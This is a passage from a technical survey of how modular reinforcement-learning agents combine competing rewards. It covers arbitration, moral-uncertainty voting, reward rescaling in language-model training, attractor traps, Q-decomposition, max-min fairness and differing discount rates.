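| Total | 0.4 | 1.57 |
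| Total with food agent times 10 | 7.6 | 7.15 |

The sum rule sends the bunny left at first, but towards the wolf after the change. Any factor above 7.5 would have this effect.

Arbi-Q had an advantage in the experiment because its arbitrator learned from the same score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge the results, while the sum rule had no access to that score. The comparison therefore shows that Arbi-Q can cope with mismatched agents, but not that it would beat a sum whose weights had been tuned on the score.

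Simpkins and Isbell describe the arbitrator as a special agent that is allowed to be a dictator. We can also see Arbi-Q as having a different dictator in each state, since the trained arbitrator might obey the wolf agent when the wolf is near and the food agent when it isn't. Obeying one agent in a state satisfies the other conditions in that state, but rules out compromise actions.

Arbi-Q's main drawback is that someone has to write an overall reward. Humphrys' robot learned to jump in and out of its charging point because its overall reward was badly written. The arbitrator may also need the whole state as input. For the bunny, with 15,625 states and a choice of two agents, it would then store 31,250 values. A single learner choosing among four moves would need 62,500, so Arbi-Q only halves the table unless the designer can simplify the arbitrator's input.

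### Learning a weight for each agent

A system called GRACIAS can learn from an overall reward and still take compromise actions. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained its arbitrator to give every agent a weight between 0 and 1 in each state. The body then takes the action with the highest weighted total:

max_a Σ_i w_i(x) Q_i(x,a)

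With equal weights, this is the sum rule. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, a single agent chooses the body's action, as in Arbi-Q. If C's rewards were ten times too large, the arbitrator could learn to correct for this by making C's weight a tenth as large. With the original numbers, the body would take action 4 if C's weight were between two and six times that of A and B.

Changing the weights can't always lead to a compromise being chosen. In the example with rewards of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.9, 0.9), RMOD's equal weights favoured an unbalanced option, and any other pair of weights would too.

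Gupta and colleagues tested GRACIAS on a version of the bunny's world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert. They trained each method five times with different random seeds and regularly measured its average reward over 15 trials. When the agents' rewards were on mismatched scales, the sum rule and Arbi-Q both settled on poor behaviour, and Arbi-Q also learned slowly. GRACIAS learned faster than both and did better. A single learner eventually did about as well as GRACIAS but took longer. The bunny's world was also tested with five sets of reward scales. GRACIAS learned well with all of them, while the sum rule did poorly with many.

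Gupta and colleagues deliberately chose mismatched scales on which the sum rule did badly, so their comparison does not show how often mismatched rewards cause trouble. In another test, they searched for scales that suited the sum rule. With these, it did well in the bunny's world and on the racetrack, and at first learned slightly faster than GRACIAS because it had no weights to learn. It still failed to learn a good policy in Qbert. Gupta and colleagues think this is because each job's importance varies from state to state, so a fixed scale isn't enough.

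Their results for Arbi-Q are worse than those of Simpkins and Isbell, and they point out that the predator in their own version follows the bunny almost constantly. The bunny ignores the predator when the arbitrator obeys the food agent and goes hungry when the arbitrator obeys the predator agent. In the earlier tests, Arbi-Q also needed far more training than the sum rule.

*Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends learned arbitration to modules that include hand-written rules and logic, and compares choosing one module with blending several. In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026), four controllers each propose a movement and a priority, p_j, and the arbitrator averages the movements using the weights

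α_j = e^{p_j} / Σ_k e^{p_k}

Adding 1 to one controller's priority multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.7, so the priorities also need a common scale. The controllers can learn a common scale by training together, but a controller trained elsewhere might use a different one.

### Weighing several moral theories

The same problem arises when a system has to act on several moral theories. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman gave each theory its own reward function and a credence, C_i, which is the probability that the theory is right. The natural rule is to take the action with the highest total weighted by credence:

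max_a Σ_i C_i Q_i(x,a)

Their tests were based on the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one bystander instead of several people on the main track. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and assigns −1 to each death, while deontology, which here forbids causing harm, has a credence of 0.4 and assigns −1 to diverting the trolley. With five people on the track, the credence-weighted total is −3 for doing nothing and −1 for diverting. If deontology assigned −10 to diverting, the total for diverting would be −4.6 and the system would do nothing. Neither theory specifies how many deaths are as bad as one forbidden act.

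Ecoffet and Lehman tried two methods that don't need the agents' values to be on a common scale. In one, Nash voting, each ethical theory is an agent with a limited budget of votes, weighted by our credence in the theory, and the agents learn how to use their budgets against one another. When there is only one trolley decision, each agent uses its whole budget no matter how many people are on the track, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether two lives are at stake or a hundred. Nash voting can also miss compromises.

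Their other method, variance voting, adapts a proposal from moral philosophy. It rescales each theory's values before adding them:

V_i(x,a) = [Q_i(x,a) − μ_i(x)] / σ_i

μ_i(x) is the theory's average value over the actions in state x, and σ_i² is the variance of its values across actions, averaged over many states. The system takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total of V_i. Because σ_i is the same in every state, utilitarianism has more influence when a hundred lives are at stake than when two are. Variance voting can also find compromises, but it breaks independence. In one test, Ecoffet and Lehman showed that adding a doomsday option that neither theory would choose could change the choice among the other options. The fifth action had the same effect on A.

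People may also disagree about how to compare the theories. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studied how to combine different people's comparisons of welfare. If their comparisons cover only levels and differences, any method that meets a few mild conditions must adopt one person's view and ignore the rest. If the comparisons also have a meaningful zero, the views can be combined by a weighted form of multiplication. A committee that disagreed about the exchange rate between deaths and forbidden acts could therefore face the original problem again when combining its members' views on that rate.

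### Rescaling rewards when training language models

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as correctness and brevity. In GRPO, a common training method, the model generates a group of responses to the same prompt and learns from how each compares with the others. *SAW* (2026) contrasts two ways of combining the rewards. GRPO adds them and then rescales the total within the group, while a variant called GDPO rescales each reward before adding them. If correctness runs from 0 to 1 and brevity from 0 to 100, brevity dominates the total in GRPO, and rescaling the total doesn't correct the imbalance. GDPO gives the two rewards comparable weight.

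According to *JudgePanel* (2026), GDPO keeps each reward's share of the weight fixed, even when all the responses get nearly the same score on that reward and it no longer provides a useful signal. *JudgePanel* instead adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that are further from their targets, and this worked better than fixed weights.

*MLREF* (2026) addresses this problem for rewards that a language model designs for another learner by combining ready-made modules. Equal weights are a poor choice because the modules' outputs differ in size as well as importance. *MLREF* bases each weight partly on the language model's assessment and partly on how closely the module's reward has tracked the learner's performance during training. It measures this tracking with a correlation, which doesn't depend on the module's units, but the designer still has to supply a measure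 of performance.

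## What the values assume about later steps

Even when all the agents use the same scale, their Q-values can mislead the arbitrator. A Q-value estimates future reward, which depends on who chooses the later actions. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent itself will choose them, but in a shared body another agent often will. Researchers call this mistaken assumption the illusion of control.

Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated it with another version of the trolley problem. The system can save the people on the track by pushing a large man, but it must first lie to the guard who protects him. Suppose the two moral theories have equal weight and there are three people on the track. The utilitarian agent assigns −1 to each death, and the deontological agent assigns −0.5 to the lie and −4 to the push. With Q-learning, their values for the first step are:

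| Agent | Lie | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −3 |
| Deontological | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | −1.5 | −3 |

The utilitarian agent values the lie at −1 because it assumes that the push will follow, while the deontological agent values the lie at −0.5 because it assumes that the push won't follow. Under the sum rule, the system lies. At the second step, pushing totals −5 and not pushing totals −3, so the system doesn't push and three people still die. In Ecoffet and Lehman's tests, systems trained with Q-learning told this pointless lie in many cases. The lie almost disappeared when the agents learned from the actions that the system actually took.

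### Waiting forever

Under the sum rule, the illusion makes some states look better than they are. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to the order of two operations. Each agent counts on its own favourite action in the next state, y, so together they value the state at the left-hand side below. The body can take only one action there, so the right-hand side is the most that the agents' numbers allow:

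Σ_i max_b Q_i(y,b) ≥ max_b Σ_i Q_i(y,b)

The left side is never smaller than the right, because no action is worth more to an agent than its favourite. The two sides are equal only if some action is a favourite of every agent. For A, B and C, the left side is 10 + 9 + 2 = 21 and the right side is 13. The difference of 8 is the total loss under action 2, which is the smallest total loss any action gives. The more the agents disagree about what to do in a state, the more the sum rule overvalues reaching it.

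This can stop the body from doing anything useful. Suppose it can reach either of two goals immediately, each worth 1 to a different agent, and reaching one ends the run. It can also wait for a step. With γ at 0.9, the Q-values are:

| | First goal | Second goal | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second agent | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

Each agent values waiting at 0.9 because it expects to reach its goal on the next step. The sum rule therefore selects waiting. The values are the same on the next step, so the rule selects waiting again, and neither agent ever reaches its goal.

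If the goals are worth r_1 and r_2, waiting has a total of γ(r_1 + r_2). The body is trapped when this is more than the larger reward:

γ > max(r_1, r_2) / (r_1 + r_2)

For equal goals, waiting has the highest total whenever γ is above 0.5. If one goal is worth three times as much as the other, γ must be above 0.75. Laroche and colleagues compare the trap to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water. The donkey faces a tie, which a coin toss would settle. In this trap, the goals can differ in value, and a random tie-break doesn't help because no other action ties with waiting.

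The worst-value and worst-loss rules also choose waiting in this example, because it has the highest minimum value, 0.9, and the smallest maximum loss, 0.1. They would choose it for any γ above 0. The best-value rule doesn't choose waiting, because 1 is more than 0.9, and W-learning doesn't because no agent suggests it. A danger of compromise actions, which the tables of Q-values don't show, is that an action can be everyone's second choice only because each agent expects to get its first choice afterwards.

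Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor if

max_a Σ_i Q_i(x,a) < γ Σ_i max_a Q_i(x,a)

They proved that this holds exactly when the body would choose to stay in the state if it could. For A, B and C, the condition is 13 < 21γ, so their state is an attractor when γ is above about 0.62. Humphrys' γ of 0.6 is just below that. A body that can't stand still may get trapped in a group of such states, moving among them without finishing any job.

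Traps can also occur when reaching one goal leaves the others available. In another of their examples, a robot has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Moving towards one fruit takes the robot further from the other two. The agents' values add up to γ + 2γ³ for a move towards a fruit and 3γ² for walking into the wall, which leaves the robot where it is. The wall has the higher total when γ is between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9, for example, the totals are 2.43 for the wall and 2.36 for a fruit.

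A low discount factor prevents these traps. If every action is deterministic and can be undone by another action, and no reward is negative, there are no attractors when γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is 1/3. Some tasks have no attractors at any γ. In scheduling, for example, working on one job may leave the others no worse off than doing nothing, so no agent has a reason to prefer waiting to another agent's action. This doesn't hold for moving around a house, where a step towards the dirt may be a step away from the fire.

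### Learning from the action the body takes

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the sum rule and changed how the agents learn. Their agents use Sarsa, a method named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. Where Q-learning uses the agent's favourite next action, Sarsa uses b, the action that the arbitrator actually takes in the new state:

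Q_i(x,a) := (1 − α) Q_i(x,a) + α [r_i + γ Q_i(y,b)]

Write Q for the total of the agents' Q-values and r for the total of their rewards. Adding the updates for all the agents gives

Q(x,a) := (1 − α) Q(x,a) + α [r + γ Q(y,b)]

This is the update that a single Sarsa learner would make if it received the summed reward. It would also choose actions in the same way, by taking the one with the highest Q. So if its initial values equal the sums of the agents' initial values, it makes the same choices as the agents, and its values equal their sums at every step.

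Once learning has settled and the arbitrator always takes the action with the highest total, Q(y,b) equals max_b Q(y,b), and the totals satisfy

Q(x,a) = E[r + γ max_b Q(y,b)]

This is the equation for the best possible behaviour on the summed reward. The maximum now comes after the sum, which removes the overvaluation.

In the example with two goals, if the body always waits, both agents learn that waiting is worth 0, so either goal then has a higher total. If the body starts taking the first goal, waiting becomes worth 0.9 to the first agent and 0 to the second. That total is still below the goal's total of 1, so the body doesn't go back to waiting. Accurate forecasts help the worst-value and worst-loss rules less, because all three actions tie under both rules and the body needs a tie-break such as leximin to choose a goal over waiting.

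The proof requires the agents to share a discount factor, because otherwise the terms γ_i Q_i(y,b) would not add up to γ Q(y,b). The agents must also share a learning rate, and their rewards must add up to what the designer wants. Fixed weights are allowed, since they only rescale the rewards. As with any Sarsa learner, the body must keep trying different actions while it learns, but less and less often.

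The most demanding condition is that every agent must observe the full state. To predict whether the house robot will go to the fire, the fire agent must observe everything that might draw the robot elsewhere, including the dirt. Each of Humphrys' eight agents would then need a table as large as the single learner's, so splitting up the learning would no longer save memory. Russell and Zimdars note that much smaller tables are still possible in some cases. Q-learning has the advantage here because an agent that assumes it will choose all later actions can ignore whatever doesn't affect its own goal.

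### Three kinds of forecast in Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues compared different assumptions about later actions in a game called Pac-Boy. The player moves in one of four directions at a time through a maze with 76 positions. Each position except the starting one has a 50% chance of holding a fruit. Eating a fruit earns 1 point, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts loses 10. A game ends when the fruit is gone or after 300 steps. The game has about 10²⁸ possible states, too many for a full table.

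They gave each possible fruit its own agent, which knew only the player's position and whether its fruit was still there. Each ghost also had an agent, which knew the positions of the player and the ghost. At the start of a game, about 39.5 agents were active on average, and the body took the action with the highest total. "Egocentric" agents used Q-learning. "Empathic" agents predicted the arbitrator's choice, as in Russell and Zimdars' method. "Agnostic" agents expected every later action to be random:

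Q_i(x,a) = E[r_i + (γ/n) Σ_b Q_i(y,b)]

This last formula contains no maximum, so agnostic values also add up correctly and can't create an attractor. But they are forecasts for a body that moves at random. A robot using them would avoid a bridge because random steps might take it over the edge.

Training lasted 50 periods of 20,000 steps, with 80 test games after each period. The highest possible score averaged 37.5, and random play scored about −80.

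| Agents | γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.9 | Went to the centre and stopped until a ghost came close |
| Egocentric | 0.4 | Near-optimal, and finished about 20 turns sooner than empathic |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | Collected most fruit but rarely all of it |
| Empathic | 0.9 | Near-optimal after 10 training periods |

The first row shows that attractors are a problem in practice. With γ at 0.9, the egocentric agents did barely better than a simple single learner. With γ at 0.4, they usually headed for the nearest fruit, which is a good strategy in this maze, and dodged ghosts very well. The agnostic agents gave too much weight to distant ghosts, especially once little fruit was left to offset the danger.

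The empathic agents did well even though the proof didn't apply to them, because they saw only part of the state. They also coped better with noise than the egocentric agents. To an agent that goes straight to a fruit ten steps away, the fruit is worth 0.39 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.0003 when γ is 0.4. Small random errors in the rewards can easily hide a value as small as 0.0003. When Laroche and colleagues added such errors, the empathic agents outperformed the egocentric ones even when the variance of the empathic agents' errors was 100 times larger.

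A wrong forecast may still be useful if it is much easier to learn. In a separate test, a player had to collect five fruits on a small grid. The true value of a position depends on the best of 120 orders for collecting them. The egocentric total adds up γ^d for the five fruits, where d is the distance to each. Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks to predict these values from only 1,000 examples. Perfect knowledge of the true values would have led to much better play, but the networks learned the egocentric values more easily and played better with them. The exception was when γ was close to 1 and attractors appeared.

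### Fair at every step or over the whole run

Russell and Zimdars' result holds because adding up each agent's rewards over time and then adding those totals together gives the same answer as adding the agents' rewards together at each step and then over time. The two answers can differ if we take the maximum or minimum across agents instead of the sum.

Suppose two agents receive rewards at each of two steps, and each step offers the same three actions, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If we count only immediate rewards, the worst-value rule takes the third action because its lowest reward is 0.4, compared with 0 for the other two. The worst-loss rule also takes it, because its largest loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for the other two. Both rules protect the worst-off agent at each step, but each agent ends up with 0.8, when it would have had 1 if the body had taken the first action and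 then the second.

The lowest total over a run is at least the sum of the lowest rewards at each step, and may be higher:

min_i Σ_t r_i(t) ≥ Σ_t min_i r_i(t)

For the alternating plan, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. For the maximum, the inequality goes the other way. Under the best-value rule, the highest reward is 1 at both steps whether one agent gets both rewards or the agents take turns. So the rule doesn't distinguish a run in which one agent ends with 2 from one in which no agent ends with more than 1.

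Better forecasts don't solve this. At the last step, the Q-values are the same whatever happened before, so the worst-value rule picks the third action. At the first step, accurate forecasts add 0.4 to every Q-value, so the rule picks the third action again. The rule doesn't account for past rewards. If the arbitrator adds what each agent has already received to that agent's Q-values, then after first-step rewards of (1, 0) the possible final totals are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1.4, 0.4), and the rule picks the second action. The sum rule doesn't need a record of past rewards, because they add the same amount to every action's total.

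*Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) makes the same point with 24 doughnuts shared among three children. To judge whether the sharing was fair, we have to count how many each child has had. The paper distinguishes fairness at the end of a process from fairness at regular intervals or at every point along the way. In the example above, taking turns is fair after two steps but not after one. A designer who needs fairness at every moment, perhaps because the run might stop without warning, therefore has a reason to choose the third action after all.

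Fairness over a whole run is also harder to learn. Standard methods build up the value of a run one step at a time, and *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that they can't be applied directly to most measures of fairness. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2022) adapts Q-learning to maximise the geometric mean of the objectives' long-term rewards, a form of the product rule. The resulting program can choose different actions in the same state at different times, and it outperformed both programs that couldn't do this and methods based on weighted sums.

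### Learning to raise the lowest return

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, applied the worst-value rule to complete policies instead of single actions:

max_π min_i J_i(π)

J_i(π) is the expected total discounted reward for objective i over the whole run if the body follows policy π. In the paper's example, the state never changes and three actions are worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) to the two objectives. With γ at 0.9, always taking the third action gives each objective 10. Choosing between the first two at random each time gives each objective an expected 15. Always taking the first gives 30 to one objective and nothing to the other.

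The program looks for weights that minimise the best possible weighted total. A single learner then controls every step and learns from one weighted reward, so it has no illusion of control. In the example, the weights are equal and the best weighted total is 15, which is correctly the highest value the lowest return can reach. But the weights alone don't produce the right behaviour, because always taking the first action also has a weighted total of 15, although one objective gets nothing. Park and colleagues therefore add a small reward for randomness, which makes the program divide its choices almost equally between the first two actions.

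They tested this in a maze of four rooms containing one object of one type and three of another, near different exits. They compared it with a program that learned from the average of the rewards and one that took the minimum inside every update, closer to a stepwise rule. The average numbers of objects collected were:

| Method | First type (1 available) | Second type (3 available) |
|---|---|---|
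| Whole-run minimum | 0.96 | 2.88 |
| Average of the rewards | 0.76 | 2.56 |
| Minimum inside each update | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The last method learned slowly because its values started at zero. The minimum stayed at zero until the program had collected both types of object, which rarely happened early in training. However, this maze is a weak test of fairness because collecting everything is best for both objectives, so a perfect learner using the average would do it too.

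A simulated road junction was a better test, because a green light for one road delays the others. Each of the four roads got a lower reward the longer its cars waited, and more traffic came from the north and south. The lowest return for any road was −1,455 with Park and colleagues' method, −1,837 with the minimum taken inside each update and −2,397 with the average. Park and colleagues' method had learned to give the northern and southern roads 73% of the weight.

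In Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, some of the same researchers recast the problem as a game between a learner, which tries to raise the weighted total, and an adversary, which sets the weights to lower it. The adversary updates each weight by a simple formula:

w_i(new) ∝ w_i^β exp[−(1 − β) J_i / τ]

Here β is between 0 and 1, and τ controls how evenly the weight is spread. If two objectives start with equal weights and have returns of 2 and 0, then with β at 0.5 and τ at 1 the new weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so the objective with the lower return gets more weight but the other still counts. The new program needs less memory and time than the earlier one, which had to keep many copies of its Q-network to work out how to change the weights. Byeon and colleagues also proved that, with full tables, the policy itself converges,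 whereas the earlier guarantee covered only the average of the policies tried during training.

Other work handles far more objectives. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) raises the reward of the worst-off group when people belong to many overlapping groups. The number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of characteristics that define them.

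A policy that is fair on average can still be unfair every time it runs. Suppose a program tosses a coin at the start, then takes either the (3, 0) action or the (0, 3) action throughout. Both objectives have the same expected return, but one of them always gets nothing. Tossing a coin at every step is only a partial remedy. Over two steps without discounting, the three plans compare like this:

| Plan | Expected total for each objective | Average of the lower total |
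|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at each step | 3 | 1.5 |
| Take (1, 1) twice | 2 | 2 |
| Take turns | 3 | 3 |

*Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) argues that the last column matters more when a policy will run only once, as in a rescue mission or a medical treatment. Its program predicts the full range of possible future returns for each action and adds the rewards received so far before applying the measure of fairness. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) also found that remembering past rewards and choosing some actions at random both made policies fairer. Siddique, Li and Cao trained a set of policies for different preferences, so a user could change the balance later.

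### Agents with different discount rates

The sum rule doesn't need a record of past rewards, but this changes if the agents discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a body that can either work or play at each step. The play agent gets 0.5 for each step of play and has a γ of 0.5. The work agent gets 0.3 for each step of work and has a γ of 0.9. The totals for four plans are:

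| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the totals will be the same tomorrow, so the best plan will again be to play first. The body therefore puts off work every day and plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

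Sarsa doesn't help here. If the body always plays, accurate forecasts for playing now total 1.00. Working for one step and then returning to play is worth 0.3 to the work agent and 0.5 to the play agent, a total of 0.8. So the arbitrator keeps choosing play, and the agents' forecasts remain correct.

Pitis proved that no adjustment of fixed weights can solve the problem in general. He required the agents and the body to have consistent preferences over uncertain outcomes, and to stick to their plans unless something changes. The body must also be indifferent between two prospects whenever all the agents are, and the method must work for any agents and give each of them some influence. The consistency and indifference requirements together make the body's values a weighted sum of the agents' values. If the play agent likes two prospects equally, only the work agent's preference between them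 counts, so the body must discount at the work agent's rate. If the work agent likes them equally, the body must discount at the play agent's rate. The body can meet both demands only if the two rates are equal.

His solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the arbitrator multiplies each agent's weight by that agent's discount factor. If both weights start at 1, then after one step the play agent has a weight of 0.5 and the work agent 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the body now starts work as planned. The arbitrator has to store only one extra number for each agent.

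This keeps the body to its original plan at the expense of the less patient agent. After ten steps, the play agent's weight is about 0.3% of the work agent's, so the body would hardly respond if play became much more valuable. Pitis suggests a compromise that he calls historical discounting, in which the weights drift back towards their starting values:

w_i(new) = η w_i γ_i/γ + (1 − η) w_i(start)

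Here γ is the discount factor for the body as a whole, and η is between 0 and 1. He tried this on a case in which the body's priorities shift gradually over the first ten steps towards playing once every ten steps. With η at 1, the body plays once and then works forever, ignoring the shift. With η at 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps, and then plays every tenth step. Judged by the body's priorities at the first step, that plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.2 for never changing course.
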